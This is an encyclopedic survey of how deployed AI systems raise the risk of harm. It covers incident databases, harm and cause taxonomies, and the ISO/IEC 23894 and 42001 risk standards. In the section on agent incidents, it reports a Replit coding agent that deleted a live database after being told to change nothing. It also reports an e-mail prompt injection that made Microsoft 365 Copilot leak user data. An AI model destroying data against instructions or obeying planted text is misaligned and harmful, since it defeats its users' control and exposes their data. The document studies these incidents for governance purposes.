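# Classifications of the ways deployed AI systems increase the risk of harm

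## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify a risk?

A risk-amplifying factor is a feature of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the way people use it, that makes harm more likely, more severe, more widespread or harder to correct. AI systems turn data into predictions, recommendations, decisions, text or images, and organisations use them to screen loan applications, steer vehicles and answer customers. Researchers, regulators, standards bodies and the maintainers of public incident databases have tried to classify the ways these uses can cause harm. Their classifications conflict, partly because they use the same few terms to mean different things, so this section defines those terms first.

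### Harm, risk and risk source

Harm is damage or loss to people, property, communities or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition of risk from the European Union's AI Act. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the same two factors. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area, because the explosion would hurt more people even though it is no more likely.

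A risk source is anything that, alone or with other things, can give rise to risk. The term comes from technical standards, and Gipiškis and colleagues place risk sources before harms in the causal chain. A risk source can be a technical fault, something an operator did or failed to do, or even a safety measure that doesn't work as intended. Some standards call a risk source a "hazard", which can be confusing because the OECD uses "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm.

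Causes, such as biased training data, need to be kept separate from harms, such as a refused loan. A phrase like "the risk of bias" can mean the skewed records that a model learned from, the higher error rate that resulted, or the family that could not buy a house. Somebody who counts all three has counted one event three times. Causes and harms also don't match one to one. The same skewed records could produce a refused loan in a bank and a missed diagnosis in a hospital, and a bank can refuse a good applicant because of an outdated address, without any bias. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find the same distinction among existing classifications, some of which sort events by why they occurred and others by what damage they did. They see a use for both, since they help answer different questions.

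### From deployment to harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) calls the series of events between a system's deployment and the resulting harm the "chain of harm". Hoffmann requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, and sorts the factors driving these chains into six mechanisms.

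One of the incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares with companies' financial filings shows the chain from cause to harm. On 5 December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The can released concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in pepper spray, and twenty-four workers went to hospital. The puncture was a cause, the spray then spread, and the injuries were the harm. If the can had held shaving foam, or if nobody had been working nearby, the same fault would only have ruined the can.

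Three roles recur along these chains. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it or interacts with it. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI develops a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer deploys it, and the insurer's customers use it. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The person harmed may hold none of these roles. For example, a loan applicant might never see the system that scored the application, because the loan officer is the user.

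Sources define these roles differently. The AI Act uses "provider" for, roughly, the developer that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and it does not treat a person using AI privately as a deployer. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harmful events, applies "deployer" to anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, including attackers. In one case, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the database listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, the company whose AI system they had exploited. A ranking of deployers by number of incidents would therefore measure different things under the two definitions.

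### Four routes of amplification

An AI system amplifies a risk when it makes the risk larger than it would otherwise have been, so the term implies a comparison. The baseline might be the same task done without AI, or the same system used on a smaller scale or under closer supervision. A system's involvement in a harm does not by itself show that it amplified the risk, since the harm may also occur without AI. Human loan officers, for example, also turn away good applicants.

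An AI system can amplify a risk in four ways. The simplest is by making the harm more likely. For example, a lender that adopts a model that misreads irregular incomes will refuse a larger share of creditworthy freelancers than before.

A risk becomes more severe when each failure does more damage. A support chatbot that can only talk wastes a customer's time when it fails, but one that can also change login details can give a thief access to the customer's account.

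Wider reach exposes more people, uses or decisions to the possible harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news reports, describes a New York fraud case in which three people cloned the voices and images of executives and lawyers, targeted thousands of businesses and stole $129 million. AI widened the fraud's reach if the three could not have deceived as many firms with ordinary forged e-mails. That is probably true, but the entry does not establish it.

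The fourth route is weaker detection or correction, where errors go unnoticed for longer or the people affected cannot get them fixed. Automated checks are not enough on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If those people stop looking, or never had a way to complain, a good part of the detection is lost.

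This four-way split helps organise the discussion but is not a standard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly lists severity, scope, geographic scale, reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm. The routes also overlap, because reach and detection both change how probable harm is or how much of it there will be, so they are not separate components under the strict definition of risk. Separating them is still useful in practice because the developer largely determines how often a model errs, while the deployer chooses how many decisions to give it and how many people to pay to check them.

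An invented example shows how much those choices can matter. A system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 10 errors. Human reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving 2. In general:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The deployer then expands the system to 100,000 decisions a day. It hires more reviewers, but only enough to read half the files, so the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 40%. The model is unchanged and still gets 1% of decisions wrong, which is now 1,000 errors a day. Reviewers catch 400 of these, leaving 600 uncaught, 300 times as many as before the expansion.

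Of that increase, a factor of 100 comes from reach and a factor of 3 from weaker detection, because the share of errors that go uncaught has risen from 20% to 60%. Only the second factor affects a single applicant, whose chance of receiving an uncaught wrong decision has risen from 0.2% to 0.6%. An applicant and a regulator could therefore disagree about how bad the expansion is even if both have their numbers right.

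It would be hard to undo this through better accuracy alone. Halving the error rate would still leave 300 uncaught errors a day. To get back to 2 a day, the developer would have to cut errors to one in 30,000 decisions, or the reviewers would have to catch 99.8% of them. A test of the model before and after the expansion would show no difference. The example leaves out severity and treats every uncaught error alike, though some applicants would get the loan elsewhere.

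### Six recurring factors

Six factors recur in the classifications and incident records. Misleading outputs are false or distorted outputs that a person could take as reliable. Poor robustness means a system stops performing well when inputs or conditions change, or when somebody attacks it. Use outside the intended context covers systems that people apply to tasks, populations or conditions the developer did not design them for, as well as systems that work as designed but do not fit the setting. A discriminatory effect is a worse outcome or error rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. AI lowers the barriers to harmful acts when it lets people do damage they could not have done, or not as easily, by other available means. Human accountability is lost when no identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences.

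The list does not fully separate causes from harms. "Discriminatory effect", for example, covers both a system's higher error rate for one group, which is a cause, and the refused loans that follow, which are harms. A single factor can also increase risk in more than one way. A misleading output can raise the probability of a bad decision and, if it is fluent enough, make the mistake harder to spot.

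### Three collections of incidents

Most of the evidence about these factors comes from AI incidents, events in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Three public collections supply much of this evidence. One is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that launched in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. Its editors group news articles, court filings and other reports about the same event into one record, so a crash, the lawsuit over it and the regulator's later findings count as one incident.

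The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is slightly older. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and grew into an independent public resource. Besides single events, it covers broader matters such as misleading marketing and job displacement. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

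The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a news platform, which processes over 150,000 articles a day, to find events connected with AI. Language models then classify those events as incidents, hazards or unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article, and each event gets the most common label. On 5 December 2026 the monitor showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, about 800 more than a month before.

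These totals are not comparable, and they also carry the biases of public reports. When Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the three collections in September 2026, they kept only the monitor's entries that involved actual harm and a contribution by an AI system, and they merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the monitor.

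### What counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms that count are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened for the event to be an incident. They call an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard, and they explicitly include near misses in that category.

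The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one.

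The two definitions also differ on harm done during development. Perset and Aranda count harm done before a system is in wide use, such as when training a model on proprietary material infringes copyright. The database's editors require the AI itself to play a part in the harm, so they do not accept an event only because someone collected data to train AI.

Near misses are the hardest events to classify. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm when a system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in damage, and something independent of the system stopped it. A robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power would qualify, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually wouldn't, because a built-in safeguard stopped it.

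Real cases can be hard to classify. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed an autonomous vehicle, run by Grab, that nearly hit a schoolgirl at a crossing in Singapore before a safety operator intervened. Under the OECD's paper this is a hazard, but the monitor's language model labelled it an incident. A month later, the model also labelled as an incident a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the target, an 81-year-old man, lost any money. Under the database's rules, the scam looks like near harm, and so an incident. The Singapore case is harder because a safety operator's job is to intervene and, under the guide, an "AI system" may include its human operators, so an editor could defend either answer.

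*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a definition of an incident that includes near misses, while noting that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. A collection limited to realised harm contains only cases where nobody prevented the harm in time. Including near misses adds cases where a check worked or people were lucky, but the classifier must then judge a harm that never happened, including how bad it would have been.

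Suppose that in the invented example every uncaught error does harm and every caught error counts as a near miss (under the database's rule it might not, if the reviewers are part of the system). If only harms are counted, the expansion raises the deployer's incidents from 2 a day to 600, a 300-fold increase. If near misses are counted too, incidents rise from 10 a day to 1,000, a 100-fold increase. Including near misses gives a lower growth rate, but people need the near-miss count to work out that reviewers now miss three in five errors.

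## What classifications have been built from incident records?

Researchers have built several classifications by reading incident records and grouping the cases. Most sort incidents by cause, and a few sort them by the resulting harm. The classifications also differ in how much guesswork they require, because news reports tend to describe the harm in detail but give little information about the system behind it.

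The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. Its *List of taxonomies* contains a harm taxonomy from CSET, a scheme for technical causes called Goals, Methods and Failures, and two taxonomies from MIT, one of which records who or what caused a risk, when, and whether on purpose. Contributors are responsible for their own schemes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

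### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann sorts incidents by the mechanisms at work in the chain of harm, so one incident can have several. Three of the six mechanisms involve somebody who means to do harm. In harm by design, the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with weapons, or apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In AI misuse, the user uses a system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' voice synthesis model. In attacks on AI systems, somebody breaks into or manipulates the system to extract information, corrupt its behaviour or shut it down. Most attacks in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

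The other three mechanisms are unintentional. AI failures cover errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated home care to people with disabilities mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. Failures of human oversight occur when the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes. Sometimes they have little chance to, as in the many crashes where driver assistance handed back control less than a second before impact. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it still does damage where it is deployed. Hoffmann's example is a scheduling tool at Starbucks that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic and left workers with unpredictable hours and pay.

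Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. CSET had not picked those incidents at random, and the database had grown by over half since the work began in 2023, so Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents. The six mechanisms still covered them. This test of coverage was fairly easy to pass, since a category as broad as "AI failures" includes almost any technical fault. It does not show that a second reader would have sorted the incidents in the same way.

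### What the split by intent is good for

Dividing the mechanisms by intent helps to show whose behaviour has to change. If a developer builds an app to make fake nudes, banning such apps addresses the source of the problem. Banning general image generators because a user made the same picture with one makes little sense, and better safeguards or restricted access are more promising. Nobody intended the harm in the Arkansas case, but better testing might have caught the algorithm's error before deployment, or a working complaints procedure might have done so afterwards.

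Distinguishing harm by design from misuse depends on evidence that outsiders often lack. A fake nude in a news story could come from an app built for that purpose or from a general model that somebody misused, and readers can't tell which from the picture alone. In Hoffmann's random sample, 48 of the 200 incidents could have been either. Both categories are intentional, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the main division between intentional and unintentional harm.

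Negligence and recklessness are harder to classify as intentional or unintentional, because they fall between meaning to do harm and having no idea it would follow. A negligent deployer fails to consider a harm it should have foreseen, while a reckless one sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum and classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is reasonable, since the evidence would usually have to come from inside the company, but it means that a case can be classified as unintentional because the company kept the evidence secret.

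Suppose a memo showed that Starbucks managers had been warned about the effect on workers' incomes and decided that the savings were worth it. (There is no sign of such a memo, and Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship.) "Unintentional" would understate the managers' responsibility, but "harm by design" would also be wrong, because hardship was not their aim. Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The US Model Penal Code, for instance, separates purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Hoffmann suggests that future work could also divide intent more finely.

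Hoffmann classifies as harm by design the cases in which several online marketplaces, including Amazon India, allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own brands. Yet these companies, like Starbucks, presumably wanted to make money, not to hurt anyone, so the distinction can be hard to draw. The best defence of it is probably that a marketplace gains *through* its rivals' lost sales, whereas unpredictable shifts are a by-product of cutting labour costs. Even someone who accepts that argument could doubt that this difference should separate two incidents at the top level of a classification.

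Careless use is also hard to classify. Hoffmann limits misuse to malicious acts and excludes cases such as students who harm their own learning by having AI do their homework. If someone who means no harm relies on a chatbot for a task it is unfit for, the case therefore has no obvious category unless the chatbot also made an error.

### Inferring technical causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme covers the technology in more detail. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presented it as three linked sets of tags, which describe what the system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical causes led to the failure. Annotators can add a new tag when an incident needs one.

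In the worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, after Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew. The annotator first tags the system's goal as "Translation", which is plain from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". The annotator uses these incidents, the reports and general expertise to infer how the system was probably built, and then why it probably failed. The failure tags are "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

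Annotators label each tag "known" if they are nearly certain it applies and "potential" if it is only more likely than usual to apply. They also link each tag to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of the tags were "potential", and the average incident had 1.2 goals and 3.78 failure causes. Readers who distrust the "potential" tags can exclude them, but they would lose much of what the scheme adds to the news reports.

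When annotators use past incidents as a guide, early guesses can become precedent. If the first annotators wrongly blame limited training data for translation errors, later ones will find that tag on every similar case and be more inclined to use it again. The links to passages should make such a mistake easier to trace, but only if someone checks them.

The scheme also includes only technical causes of failure. In the translation case, police officers arrested a man over a machine translation of a greeting. That looks at least partly like a failure of human oversight in Hoffmann's terms, but neither of the two failure tags reflects it. Pittaras and McGregor planned to bring in experts in ethics, governance and human factors later.

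*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Each incident had to have a documented root-cause analysis, so there was less need to guess at causes. Of these incidents, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. The paper identifies 23 failure modes and groups them into five categories by where the fault began: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration. "Integration" here refers to problems such as mismatched data types between components, and is unrelated to Hoffmann's integration harm. However, an incident could qualify without harming anyone, as long as users noticed an effect or an engineer got an alert.

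### From systems that do not work to generative AI

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues (2022) argued that many deployed AI systems do not work, and that researchers, journalists and policymakers were debating the ethics of these systems before asking whether they did anything useful. They grouped 283 cases from the AIAAIC repository into four kinds of failure, with ten subtypes.

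Impossible tasks are either conceptually impossible, such as reading a person's criminality from a photograph of their face, or impossible in practice, for example because the necessary data do not exist. Engineering failures cover faulty design, faulty implementation and missing safety features. Post-deployment failures cover poor robustness, adversarial attacks and unanticipated interactions. Communication failures occur when a developer or seller falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what a system can do. This last group is a useful addition because neither Hoffmann's mechanisms nor the technical causes in Pittaras and McGregor's scheme have an obvious place for a product whose main problem is false or exaggerated claims about it.

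The taxonomy came from narrower systems, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced it and applied it to general-purpose AI, where an "impossible task" means any goal beyond the system's capability. The taxonomy fits less well when a system causes harm by working correctly. For example, a deepfake that persuades an employee to wire money to a thief involves no functional failure.

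Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University classified 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). They started with Raji and colleagues' categories and split implementation failures into three more specific modes, including hallucination, where a system presents false claims as fact. They then added failures in how people use the technology, because many incidents did not fit anywhere else. Their classification has 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", which are failures of the system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it. The modes fall into four categories by the stage at which they arise.

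| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use | The developer gathers data indiscriminately, for example without informed consent |
| Design | Poor quality training data | The data contain social biases, bad information or too much of one type of content |
| Design | Resource demands | Training or running the system takes a heavy toll in physical or human resources |
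| Development and evaluation | Hallucination | The system presents false or misleading claims as fact |
| Development and evaluation | Failure of commonsense reasoning | The output is wrong for want of basic logic |
| Development and evaluation | Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or creates a new problem |
| Development and evaluation | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output falls short of users' expectations, for example because it is gibberish |
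| Development and evaluation | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | Somebody's hostile prompt makes the system misbehave |
| Release | Lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations | The developer does not explain the system's performance in terms users can follow |
| Release | Unanticipated use | The developer overlooks a plausible use |
| Use | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Somebody uses AI where others expected human skill or effort |
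| Use | Contested use | Nobody can be sure whether AI played a part, as when a student faces a false accusation of cheating |
| Use | Improper use | The user applies AI to work that needs professional training or must meet industry standards, and does not check the output properly |
| Use | Malicious use | Somebody uses AI to harm others, for example through fraud or disinformation |

Two of the researchers coded each incident for as many failure modes as applied. When lawyers submit information invented by an AI system to a court, for example, the incident is coded as both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the system made the error and the lawyers did not check it. The two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They also recorded up to two harms and up to two affected groups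 for each incident, so the scheme can be used to link a failure to its victims.

When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. "Contested use" is an odd fit for a taxonomy of AI failures, since the AI may have had nothing to do with the event. The researchers treat the links between failures and harms as correlations that more rigorous investigation could test, and do not claim to have established causes.

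### Classifications of harm

Harm-based schemes do not classify what caused the harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed CSET's earlier framework over a year in which they annotated about 100 incidents. The framework divides harm into tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, and intangible harm, such as biased treatment or a violation of rights. They made this division because annotators agreed more readily about a death than about a case like that of a football club's AI camera, which kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would call it emotional distress.

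The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that reasonably could have occurred. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The result is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, and a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. If the junction is empty, the fault is still a "harm issue" because it could hurt somebody another day. In the version for the AI Incident Database, they drew these distinctions only for tangible harm, because the news reports rarely had enough detail to draw them for intangible harm.

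A mixed group of more than 25 volunteers built the AIAAIC taxonomy, published in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). They drew on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and over 1,500 entries in the AIAAIC repository. They tested their draft in nine rounds, produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and revised definitions where annotators disagreed. The published taxonomy has 69 specific harms under nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

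Abercrombie and colleagues left causes out so that the taxonomy would not depend on any particular technology. The arrest over the mistranslated greeting would be a human rights harm whatever had caused it. This makes the taxonomy easy to use for somebody who knows only what happened to the victim, but of little help to an engineer who wants to prevent the next case. Its labels can also mislead anyone who uses more than one scheme. A "potential" harm in the AIAAIC taxonomy is one that is reasonably likely to occur, while a "potential" cause in Goals, Methods and Failures is one that the annotator isn't sure about, though it may well have operated already.

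Li and colleagues also started from AIAAIC's harms and ended up with 41 harms in 12 categories. They added one they had not found in earlier work, "overburdening ecosystems", after magazines closed their submission portals because of a flood of AI-generated stories.

### A registry for agents

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as running code or sending e-mail, instead of only producing text for a person to read. Some recent work classifies their incidents separately. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and agents failed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the mechanics of what the agent did and on how the event came to light.

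Two of the registry's cases show why it uses a separate scheme. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. Both became known as AI incidents, but only the Replit case had a documented victim, so the registry codes it as realised harm and the Copilot case as demonstrated capability.

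The registry describes each incident in several fields rather than assigning it a cause from a single list. A field is left blank or marked "unknown" if the source doesn't give the information. One field records the causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or a person only drew a response from it. Another records how the incident came to light, which can be through an attack in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a responsible disclosure of a vulnerability, or a research demonstration. Other fields cover the agent's autonomy during the event, the type of system and the trigger. Kumar and colleagues also match records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, and most of the matched records fall under more than one risk.

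Merging duplicates among 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source left 487 records. Each needed a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed them all with the existing labels in view. A record can be a single accident, a whole criminal campaign or a vulnerability that nobody exploited, so it is a broader unit than an AI incident. The field for realised harm is therefore needed to identify which records involved actual harm. Only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations did.

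Separating out failures without an attacker also revealed a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involved instructions planted by an attacker, so the set did not cover the 92 safety failures in the registry that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents, though this finding concerns failures that were not attacks.

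### How the schemes match the six factors

Nobody designed these schemes around the six risk-amplifying factors, so some placements below are debatable. "None" means that a scheme has no clear category for that factor. The table omits *Compound AI System Reliability* because its categories are software components, and most of the failures it describes would come under poor robustness or misleading outputs.

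| Factor | Hoffmann | Pittaras and McGregor | Raji and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading outputs | Part of AI failures | Technical causes only, such as limited training data | Part of implementation failures | Hallucination; failure of commonsense reasoning | Partly: a person acted on the output |
| Poor robustness | AI failures; attacks on AI systems | Tags such as "Concept Drift" | Robustness issues; adversarial attacks | Adversarial prompting; failure of guardrails | Prompt injection and other triggers |
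| Use outside the intended context | Integration harm | None | Impossible tasks; unanticipated interactions | Unanticipated use; improper use | None |
| Discriminatory effects | Part of AI failures | "Distributional Bias" | None | Part of poor quality training data | Mostly outside its scope |
| Lowered barriers to harmful acts | AI misuse; harm by design | None | None | Malicious use | Misuse as a trigger; excludes deepfakes |
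| Loss of human accountability | Partly: failures of human oversight | Partly: "Lack of Transparency" | None | Partly: improper use | Partly: autonomy and causal role |

These classifications give discriminatory effects little separate treatment, although people often raise them. Hoffmann groups biased output with every other kind of AI failure, and the registry excludes bias audits and non-generative systems that determine eligibility. The harm-based schemes do better. Hoffmann and Frase gave differential treatment its own category in their version for the AI Incident Database so that they could study it separately from other rights violations.

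The schemes don't show whether AI lowered the barriers to causing harm. The label "malicious use" means that somebody did harm with AI, but it doesn't indicate whether they could have done it just as well without AI.

The accountability row is weaker than it looks. Its entries mostly concern people who failed to check a system, or how far the system acted alone, and none records whether anyone had to answer for the result. In Arkansas, recipients kept complaining about their reduced hours, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Under Hoffmann's scheme, the miscalculation is an AI failure, and it would have been classified the same way if somebody had corrected it after the first complaint.

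## What do standards, laws and risk catalogues count as a source of risk?

A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system usually has no incident to study, so standards on AI risk list conditions for it to check. One such list is in an annex to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for organisations that develop, supply or use AI.

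### The seven risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894

Complexity of environment is the range of situations a system might meet. A developer may be able to list every situation that a sorting machine in a closed room could meet, but nobody can do so for a self-driving car, so the car's training and test data will miss some. The standard counts this incomplete knowledge as a source of risk in itself.

Lack of transparency and explainability covers two problems. An organisation may not tell people what they need to know about a system, such as its limitations or test results, or nobody may be able to explain in understandable terms which factors led the system to a decision. A developer who can't explain past decisions has little basis for trusting the system in untested cases. The annex also covers too much openness, since publishing details of a system can expose private data or weaken its security.

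Level of automation is how much a system does without a person. ISO's terminology standard has six levels, which Gipiškis and colleagues reproduce. At the level called "conditional automation", the system does the task while a person stands ready to take over. The handover is a risk source because that person may not be paying attention or may have too little time, as in the crashes where driver assistance gave back control less than a second before impact.

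Machine learning brings risk mainly through data. Training data can be poor from the start, become outdated as the setting changes, or contain material that an attacker planted. Some systems also keep learning during use, so their behaviour can change in ways nobody expected at deployment.

Hardware issues include defective memory cells, radiation that briefly changes a stored value, and slow networks. Moving a model to a machine with less processing power can also cause problems.

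System life cycle issues can arise at any stage from design to decommissioning. A badly tested update can make a system worse, and a company that switches a system off may find that nobody remembers how to make the decisions the system used to make. The annex also counts reuse as a life cycle issue. Its example is a system built to find faces in social network photos that somebody then uses to look for criminal suspects in surveillance footage, which requires far greater precision.

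Technology readiness is how mature a technology is for a given application. An organisation may not know what can go wrong with a new technology. It has more experience with a mature one, but it can become complacent.

These sources overlap. The face-finding system, for instance, has a life cycle issue because it was reused, but surveillance footage is also a more complex environment than holiday photos, and the training data no longer match the task. This overlap would be a problem in a classification that allowed only one cause per case, but it matters less in a checklist, where a user can tick all three.

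### How the standard pairs sources with objectives

A second annex of *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (American National Standards Institute) lists eleven objectives that these conditions could damage. Six are qualities of the system: safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The others are accountability, transparency and explainability, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and having enough good data for training and testing. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), written by an editor of the standard, sets the two lists side by side and describes AI risks as "related to" the objectives and "caused by" the seven sources.

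The annex on sources links them only loosely to objectives. It connects poor training data with fairness, safety and robustness, and automated decisions with safety, fairness and security. It connects a lack of explainability with accountability and other objectives. It names no particular objective for hardware faults, although a fault in a car's computer affects safety. A company therefore has to work out which sources threaten which objectives in its own system.

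The line between sources and objectives isn't sharp either. Transparency is an objective, for example, and its absence is a source. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, studied AI for workplace safety and produced a similar list, but they count fairness and privacy among the sources. They leave out safety because they regard it as the result of a reliable and robust system. The two documents therefore differ on whether discrimination is a source of AI risk, although they largely agree about how AI systems go wrong.

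ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO's general standard on risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* calls this an organisational approach and contrasts it with the product-safety approach of the AI Act, which is about harm to people and society. Deussen's list of ways to treat a risk includes increasing it to pursue an opportunity.

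The Starbucks scheduling tool left workers with unpredictable hours. A company whose only objective was lower labour costs could consider that tool a success. A definition of risk based on harm counts the effect on the workers regardless of the company's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 proposes fairness and safety as objectives, which brings people outside the organisation into the assessment, but only to the extent that the organisation adopts those objectives.

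### The list in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), or ISO/IEC 42001, lists the same seven sources and the same objectives. ISMS.online's *Understanding the Scope and Purpose of ISO 42001 Annex C* gives their numbering, from C.3.1 for environmental complexity to C.3.7 for technology readiness. The explanations are shorter than in ISO/IEC 23894.

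ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The requirements include a risk assessment and a separate assessment of a system's impact. ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. Both standards list sources of risk in an "informative" annex, which organisations are not obliged to follow. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not show that an organisation checked its systems for all seven sources.

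Both standards are in their first edition. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is still current, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in February 2024 (*EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*). The European version of ISO/IEC 42001 is still a draft, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

### Why standards list conditions and incident schemes list events

A condition that counts as a risk source can last for years without hurting anybody. A car that may hand control back to the driver at short notice has the same risk source on every trip, but an incident database records nothing until there is a crash or a near miss. The standard has one entry for level of automation, however many crashes the database records.

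The difference comes from what the readers can see and do. A developer can inspect its training data, a deployer can count its reviewers, and both can change what they find before anyone is hurt. An annotator working from news reports usually knows who was hurt but has to guess at the condition that led to the harm, as the many "potential" tags in the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme show.

Neither kind of list gives the probability of harm. Estimating that requires knowing how many systems have a condition and how many of those go on to cause harm. A standard contains neither number, and an incident database contains at best part of the second, because it includes only systems reported to have caused harm.

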